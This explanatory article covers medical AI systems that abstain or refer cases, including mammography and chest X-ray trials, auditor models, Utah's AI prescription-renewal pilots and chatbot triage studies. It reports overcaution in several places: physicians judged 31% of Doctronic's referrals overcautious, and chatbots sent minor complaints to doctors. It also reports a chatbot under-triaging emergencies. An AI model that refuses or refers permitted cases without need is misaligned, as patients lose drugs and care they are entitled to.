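More than three quarters of the model's answers were "normal". It left 4,432 images to clinicians, including nearly 80% of all the abnormal ones. Subtle inflammation tended to produce the most uncertain scores, so clinicians would have received many of the difficult images.

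The model's "normal" answers were also unsafe. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that abstention reliably picks out normal cases, but about 18% of the images that the model confidently called normal showed disease. That is more than three times the 5% limit in the example above. Even the quarter of cases about which a model is most certain can have a high error rate, because they are chosen only for being more certain than the rest.

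The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar images. Recalibrating its probabilities on some of those images, using their correct diagnoses, largely fixed this. A fixed limit such as 5% would then work much better, because the estimated risk of many answers would exceed it and the model would defer them. A hospital therefore needs its own diagnosed cases before it can trust the limit. Recalibration did not make the model better at telling normal from abnormal, or change which images ranked as most uncertain.

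Setting a limit on a model's error rate, instead of setting the share of cases it answers, can leave it answering few cases. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) used intensive care records to find confidence thresholds with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. When predicting death in hospital, their models could answer 86% to 97% of cases with an error rate of at most 10%, a limit that is easier to meet than it sounds because most patients survive. When predicting a stay longer than three days, the main model could answer only 15% of cases on average, even with a limit of 20%. Another rule, without a guarantee, let it answer 77%. Such a guarantee also depends on new patients resembling those whose records were used to set the threshold.

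### Retinal photographs that the software rejects

People with diabetes need regular checks for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and some clinics use AI to read the retinal photographs on the spot. The software often abstains because the photograph is too poor to read.

Rejection rates depend heavily on where the photographs are taken. In the 2018 trial that led to American approval of IDx-DR, a system that reports results without a doctor, about 4% of participants had no usable result because of image quality. Staff could retake photographs and use drops to widen the pupils. In a 2020 study of Google's retinal software at clinics in Thailand, Emma Beede and colleagues found that the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months, partly because nurses were working in rooms that were not dark enough.

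The safe response to an unreadable image was to send the patient to an eye specialist. For some patients this meant a long journey and a day off work, so nurses at some clinics discouraged people from joining the study. A strict quality threshold prevented wrong readings but also kept some people from being screened.

Patients can also drop out after the referral. In ACCESS, an American trial of retinal AI for young people with diabetes, 16 of the 25 who had an abnormal result went on to see an eye specialist. If 21% of patients had unreadable images and followed up at the same rate, between 7% and 8% of everyone screened would go without a diagnosis. The real figure might be higher, since an unreadable image is less alarming than an abnormal result. Patients can similarly fail to follow a chatbot's advice to see a doctor.

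The referral penalty in Chow's rule should include these losses. They are also a reason to first retake the photograph while the patient is still in the chair, which is less burdensome than a referral.

### Breast screening before 2024

In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), so software can do some of the reading without replacing the radiologists entirely.

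An early approach, decision referral, lets the software answer when it is confident that a mammogram is normal or highly suspicious, and leaves the rest to radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives results from a test on stored German mammograms. The software alone detected 84.6% of cancers and the average radiologist 87.2%, but the combination detected 89.8%. The combination also had the highest specificity. The software and the radiologists evidently made some of their mistakes on different women.

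CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, used a more elaborate rule. It learned from past cases at which scores clinicians had done better than the software, and deferred to them at those scores. This is close to Chow's rule with a clinician who can make mistakes. On stored British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists while missing the same proportion of cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. However, the researchers calculated these results from old records, and no clinician had to act on a deferred case.

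*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes later work by Google, whose mammography software ran live at 12 National Health Service (NHS) sites in Britain without affecting patients' care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting, which shows why live testing matters. The study also simulated replacing the second reader with the software, a simpler arrangement than CoDoC.

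### Three prospective breast studies

The largest recent studies also used simple score thresholds. They differ mainly in how many people read the mammograms the software rates as low-risk. The Swedish figures for detection and workload come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | Germany | Sweden | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818 | 105,934 | 31,301 |
| Design | Radiologists chose whether to use AI | Randomised | Both methods applied to every woman |
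| Who reads lower-risk mammograms | Two radiologists | One radiologist | Nobody |
| Change in cancers detected | +17.6% | +29% | +15.2% |
| Change in radiologists' workload | Still two readings each | −44% | −63.6% |

The German study is the closest to decision referral. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report that the software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. It classified another 1.5% as highly suspicious, and warned the radiologist about these only if the radiologist had first judged them normal. It left the remaining 42% or so unclassified. The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and the share of women called back for more tests did not rise.

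In Sweden, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) measured interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Interval cancers are particularly useful evidence because they include those that screening missed, while a higher detection rate can include slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial established that AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but did not prove that it was better.

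The Spanish trial went furthest by testing whether software could clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist reading them (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). Two radiologists also read every examination in the ordinary way, so the researchers could see what the software had missed. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software cleared 19,917 examinations, of which 11 contained cancers that the ordinary readings detected. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis, a type of mammogram that builds a three-dimensional image.

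That is about one known miss per 1,800 cleared examinations. There may have been more, because this count leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists overlooked. Overall, the AI method found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary reading. It also called back about 220 more women, or roughly seven for each additional cancer, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance. The extra recalls came from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support, not from clearing the others.

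The Swedish design has the strongest evidence so far. The Spanish results give reasonable support for clearing some mammograms without a human reader, but testing such a policy properly would require counting the interval cancers that follow it.

### Chest X-rays and the queue

Software that clears chest X-rays has a harder task, because these X-rays can show many different diseases. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model on 63,083 X-rays from five NHS hospital sites in a silent trial, meaning its answers did not affect care. The model called only 12,422 of them (20%) normal. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses among those, a rate of 0.25%, or one in 400. The study gives the rate as 0.05% of all the X-rays, but only the ones the model called normal would have gone without a prompt reading.

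In other studies, AI has cleared a larger share of X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, found an average of 42.3%, and 54.8% in a study of over half a million X-rays. The share depends largely on how many of the patients are healthy, so a hospital cannot assume that its share will match a screening programme's.

Software can also change the order in which radiologists read X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes a simulation in which the average wait for a report on a critical X-ray fell from 11.2 days to 2.7, while the wait for a normal one rose from 7.5 days to 13. A patient whose disease the software missed would also have gone to the back of the queue.

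Moving an X-ray to the front of the queue may not help the patient much if the next step is slow. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, switched AI prioritisation on and off on randomly chosen days at five NHS trusts, covering 93,326 X-rays. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. But patients still waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan, a more detailed X-ray image, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly, probably because the trusts could not arrange scans and appointments any faster.

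A deferral system adds patients to queues like these. If it refers more people each week than the clinic can see, the queue keeps growing, as it did for Waymo's remote staff. In the earlier example, a wait that doubled the burden of a referral would raise the threshold for deferring from 8% to 13%. Software with a fixed threshold would keep referring patients at 8%, even when some would be better off with an immediate answer. Raising the threshold is still a poor substitute for adding appointments, because it saves time by allowing more errors.

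### Hiding the model's poor predictions

When a clinician is already making the decision, the software can abstain by hiding its prediction. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues studied this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (2026), using a second model, an auditor, designed to identify when the first was likely to be wrong or uncertain. They used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a hospital in Boston. One task was to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and the other was to predict which would return within 30 days of discharge.

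The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but their responses to the AI were simulated. The simulated clinician changed a decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome. The clinician always accepted such a prediction if the patient was elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe main complaint. For other patients, the clinician accepted it 20% of the time.

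The table shows how well each arrangement separated patients who had the outcome from those who did not. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the score of the best of three auditors.

| Task | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician sees every prediction | Auditor hides some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
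| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions helped when the clinician was more accurate than the AI, but showing all of them worked better when the AI was more accurate. In the Boston discharge task, the auditor offset most of the decline in the clinician's performance caused by the AI, but the clinician would have done better still without the AI. A hospital therefore needs to know whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate before it installs an auditor.

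The results depend heavily on how the simulated clinicians behave. A clinician who always accepts warnings about elderly patients will accept false ones too, which makes hiding the false warnings look valuable. Changing the 20% figure made little difference, but Brown and colleagues did not test removing the other rules. Real clinicians override most medication alerts, so predictions, good or bad, might affect their decisions less than in the simulation.

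### Unequal deferral

A model can defer some groups of patients much more often than others. Suppose it defers 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If it is right on 95% of the cases it answers in each group, its reported accuracy will be the same for both, but older patients will be three times as likely to wait six weeks for a referral. Retinal screening carries this risk because cataracts, which are common in old age, make photographs harder to read.

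Forcing the model to answer equally often in both groups would replace the delays with errors. Better cameras or faster appointments for the patients it defers most would do more good. A hospital can only target these improvements if it records how often the model answers in each group.

The evidence on unequal treatment is fairly reassuring but limited. Brown and colleagues worried that an auditor might withhold useful predictions from some groups. In their simulation, hiding some of the realistic model's predictions usually reduced differences in error rates by race, age and sex. Google's study in the NHS found no systematic demographic disparities in its mammography software. Neither finding shows how long different groups would wait after a deferral.

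### What clinicians read into a deferral

A clinician may treat a deferral as a sign of disease, and sometimes this is partly right. In the German breast study, 0.6% of all women in the AI group had cancer detected, compared with 1.6% of those whose examinations were not tagged "normal". Women without the tag were therefore more likely to have cancer detected, although more than 98% of them did not.

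The tag also affected how radiologists worked. Some read the examinations with a "normal" tag in the AI software, then switched to another program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This made the group without AI look sicker, so Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for it in their analysis. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those without an opinion from the software.

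Tagging mammograms as normal is largely meant to save radiologists time, but it could also make them read less carefully. In the AI group, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 examinations that the software had classed as normal. In the control group, where neither radiologist reported with the AI software, they found 23. The counts are small (20 and 25 cancers), and radiologists chose which program to use, so the tag may not have caused the difference. The difference is still a reason to have radiologists check a random sample of tagged examinations without seeing the tag.

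Clinicians can start to ignore the difference between flagged and unflagged cases when a system flags too many. At a Singapore clinic, AI triage software classed 69.8% of 587 chest X-rays as abnormal because the clinic had set a low threshold to avoid missing disease. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) found that doctors thought the software flagged too much and often preferred to wait for the radiologist's report, which normally took about an hour.

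Clinicians may find a hidden prediction harder to interpret than an open deferral. Brown and colleagues warn that clinicians may trust the visible predictions too much if they learn that the software hides doubtful ones. Their simulated clinician drew no conclusion from a missing prediction, so the study could not measure this effect.

Software could reduce the confusion by giving its reason for deferring. A patient whose photograph is blurred needs another photograph, while a patient with a 40% probability of disease needs a prompt examination. If both get the same message, "refer to a specialist", the first may make an unnecessary journey and the second may wait too long.

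## Prescribing and advice systems that must refer the patient to a doctor

When diagnostic software in a hospital defers a case, a clinician in the same health service usually takes it, but a system that prescribes to people at home may have to refer a patient who has no doctor. Utah is testing several of these systems under a programme that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend state rules for a company. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

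In the first pilot, which began around the start of 2026, the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, for $4 each according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Nolla Health's pilot, which started on 5 October 2026, goes further by letting software write a patient's first prescription for acne.

### How Doctronic's system decides when to refer

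The safeguards appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed. The software may renew only drugs on a closed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances and injections. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

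The software then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It must refer the patient to a physician if the answers conflict, fall outside clinical guidelines or suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

When the software stops because it cannot identify the patient or read the label, the agreement requires it to give only an apology and an email address for technical support. A patient with a torn label and no doctor would get neither the drug nor a referral.

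A trigger such as "clinical complexity" also leaves the software to determine which cases qualify. In May 2026 the office proposed more specific rules for three drugs that prevent blood clots: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) would require the software to ask about unusual bruising or bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. A yes to any question would send the patient to a physician. Rules like these are much easier to test, because an inspector can enter each answer and see whether the software refers the case.

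The memorandum also gives reasons to doubt the closed list. It describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet calls for up-to-date blood tests before renewing the three clot-preventing drugs, and for a blood test around the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. It also recommends removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists one drug as removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

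Even good questions work only if the patient knows the answers. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient's kidneys are getting worse. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the software cannot. The office considered requiring access to each patient's medical records but recommended only encouraging it, partly because a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

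### Staged oversight

Utah's agreements reduce physicians' involvement as the number of cases grows. Legion Health, the third company in the table, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Its software must refer patients who report suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
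| What the software prescribes | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels |
| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5 to 10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

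Published accounts of these stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review describes Doctronic's first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test than 250 patients in total. HealthDay describes monthly checks in Nolla's final stage, but KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample.

Legion has to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. Doctronic's review protocol includes agreement as a measure but sets no minimum. August AI, which has a newer agreement to refill prescriptions for long-term conditions, needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight, HealthDay reports. Requiring approval seems safer than reducing oversight after a fixed number of patients, provided the regulators know what result they want.

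In the second stage, patients depend on the software alone for the first time. A physician who finds a mistake a week later can stop an acne cream before it does much harm, but a week may be too long for a patient who is bleeding on the blood thinner apixaban.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases can rule out

Suppose physicians check *n* cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of that result is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate, roughly *3 / n*.

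| Cases checked, all clean | Error rate that could remain | Chance of finding at least one error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

If Nolla made no serious errors in its first 100 patients, its true rate could therefore still be as high as three per 100 prescriptions. After 500 cases without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as one in 167. That may be acceptable for a cream that reddens the skin but would be alarming for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed.

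These limits hold only if the reviewing physician catches every error. If the physician catches only half, 500 clean cases can rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, double the original limit. The limits are also for all drugs combined. Nolla's 500 patients would average about 62 for each of its eight drugs, enough to rule out an error rate above about 5% for any one drug. Doctronic's first 250 patients average little more than one for each drug on its list. Because some drugs are far more common than others, physicians may never see the software handle many of the less common ones.

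Later samples are slow to reveal rare errors. If Nolla wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one each month was dangerous, a 10% sample would take ten months on average to include one. Reports of harm from patients and pharmacists could reveal a problem sooner. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, has warned of "scope creep", in which companies change a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

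### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, Utah published five months of results from its AI prescription refill pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, on the rest. They judged 31% of the referrals overcautious.

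For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended about 720 renewals, and the first physician questioned 65 of them. About 87 of the 280 referrals were overcautious. Working alone, the software would have issued the 65 renewals that the physician questioned.

A second physician reviewed the cases the first had questioned and often disagreed with the first. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of the 720 cases, leaving about 22 that neither accepted. The second physician did not review renewals the first had approved, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the pass mark Utah set for Legion, though the two pilots may count disagreements differently.

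The software's agreement with physicians also doesn't prove that its decisions were accurate. The physicians worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug, both the software and the physician could approve a dangerous renewal. The state has started an independent evaluation, which would be more useful if its doctors could interview some of the patients.

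About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk and that the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. Researchers who separately tested Doctronic's public chatbot said that flaws remained after they had alerted the company. That result may not apply to the pilot, which has some safeguards of its own, as Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes.

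Doctronic had earlier cited a 99.2% match between its software's treatment plans and clinicians' plans. That figure came from 500 urgent-care consultations and is poor evidence about renewals, where the danger is often a slow change that nobody has measured.

Nolla's figures so far come from before its launch. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, the company says its software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal tests. At that rate, doctors would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, so it would be slightly surprising if the first stage produced no disagreements.

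### Do language models recognise when to stop?

Many people ask general chatbots for medical advice. These chatbots are not limited to a fixed list of drugs, and no physician checks their answers. In a 2026 study in Nature Medicine, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, varying the details to produce 960 answers. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also sent some people with minor complaints to a doctor unnecessarily. A message directing suicidal users to a crisis line appeared less reliably when they mentioned a specific method than when they mentioned none.

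Language models can perform worse with real users than on their own. In a 2025 experiment, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where they should seek help. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people using other sources of their choice, partly because they left out important details. This is a good argument for Utah's fixed questions, because a patient may not realise that a bruise matters until asked about it.

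The models in that experiment, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, and later models give better medical answers. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, GPT-4o scored 32% and the newer o3 scored 60%. Physicians wrote the marking criteria, which cover emergency referrals and answers under uncertainty. But HealthBench does not measure whether a worried person understands the advice and acts on it.

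In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions without a definite answer, including medical cases with missing information, and found that training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24%. But companies can train models directly to abstain. OpenAI reported in 2025 that, on a test of obscure facts, its GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The two models gave almost the same number of right answers, so the newer one had mostly replaced errors with abstentions. OpenAI's test was not medical, and a medical system that declined half of all patients would create long waits for doctors.

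Google has tried a design that sends every case to a doctor, so referral does not depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Its experimental system AMIE interviews patients by text, and a 2025 version, guardrailed AMIE, may not give them individual medical advice. It takes the history and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan, and a primary care physician edits and approves the draft before the patient sees it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues compared it with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians working under the same restriction, in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. The system took better histories, wrote better drafts and led to better final decisions. Supervising it took physicians less time than full consultations had in earlier work.

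Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably understated the clinicians' abilities, because clinicians do not normally work under such a restriction. The design resembles the first stage of Utah's pilots, except that it is permanent. It avoids the statistical problem of deciding when the software can act independently, but every patient still waits for a physician. It also needs an exception for emergencies, since someone with crushing chest pain should hear at once that they need an ambulance.

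### The cost of refusing and the cost of a wrong prescription

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Its main medical objection was that a renewal is a chance to reconsider the treatment, and that patients could stay on outdated drugs "for months or years" without contact with a physician. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, similarly argued that renewals often need individual judgement. The American College of Physicians (2026) called for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

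The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason during the first stage, but it does not address the later ones. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may also never hear about a renewal, because Doctronic updates Surescripts but leaves it to patients to tell their doctor, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

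Supporters reply that ordinary care often falls short of the board's standard. The office notes in its memorandum that covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and it cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who cannot afford the drug, and faster renewals would not help them.

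The pilot's results allow a rough comparison between the harm of refusing renewals and the harm of recommending doubtful ones. In the ACCESS trial of retinal screening, nine of 25 patients with an abnormal result did not see a specialist. If the same share of Doctronic's 87 overcautious referrals per 1,000 requests never reached a doctor, about 31 people would lose a drug they should have had, while the software would recommend about 22 renewals that neither physician accepted. Refusing would then do more harm overall if losing a drug was, on average, more than about 0.7 times as harmful as a doubtful renewal. Fewer patients should drop out in the pilot itself, because Doctronic's own physicians take the referrals.

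The balance between the risks of refusing and renewing varies greatly by drug. Suddenly stopping apixaban raises the risk of stroke, so refusing to renew it can kill, as can renewing it wrongly. A temporary supply while the patient waits for a physician would often be better than either. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The office cites this as a precedent for renewing drugs on limited information, but such a refill could also be the fallback when the software refers a patient who is about to run out.

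Acne is a lower-risk condition to start with. Nolla's software treats only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in weekly and that those who do not improve go to a clinician. This gives the company a second chance to notice if it has mistaken another skin disease for acne. Refusing to treat a patient also does fairly little harm, though Nolla says Utah patients wait an average of 61 days for a dermatologist and 11 counties have none.

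Psychiatric medication is the hardest case. Up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate mental health care, according to state figures in PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, so many of the people Legion's software refers may struggle to find a clinician. But automatic renewal is most dangerous for a patient with suicidal thoughts, and referring that patient is safe only if a clinician responds quickly.

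Companies also need a reason to refer patients when renewing a prescription would be cheaper. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office asked Doctronic to delete the first clause and stop applying the cap to renewals under the pilot. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have found many referrals overcautious. The office wrote that it was not rushing toward that change.
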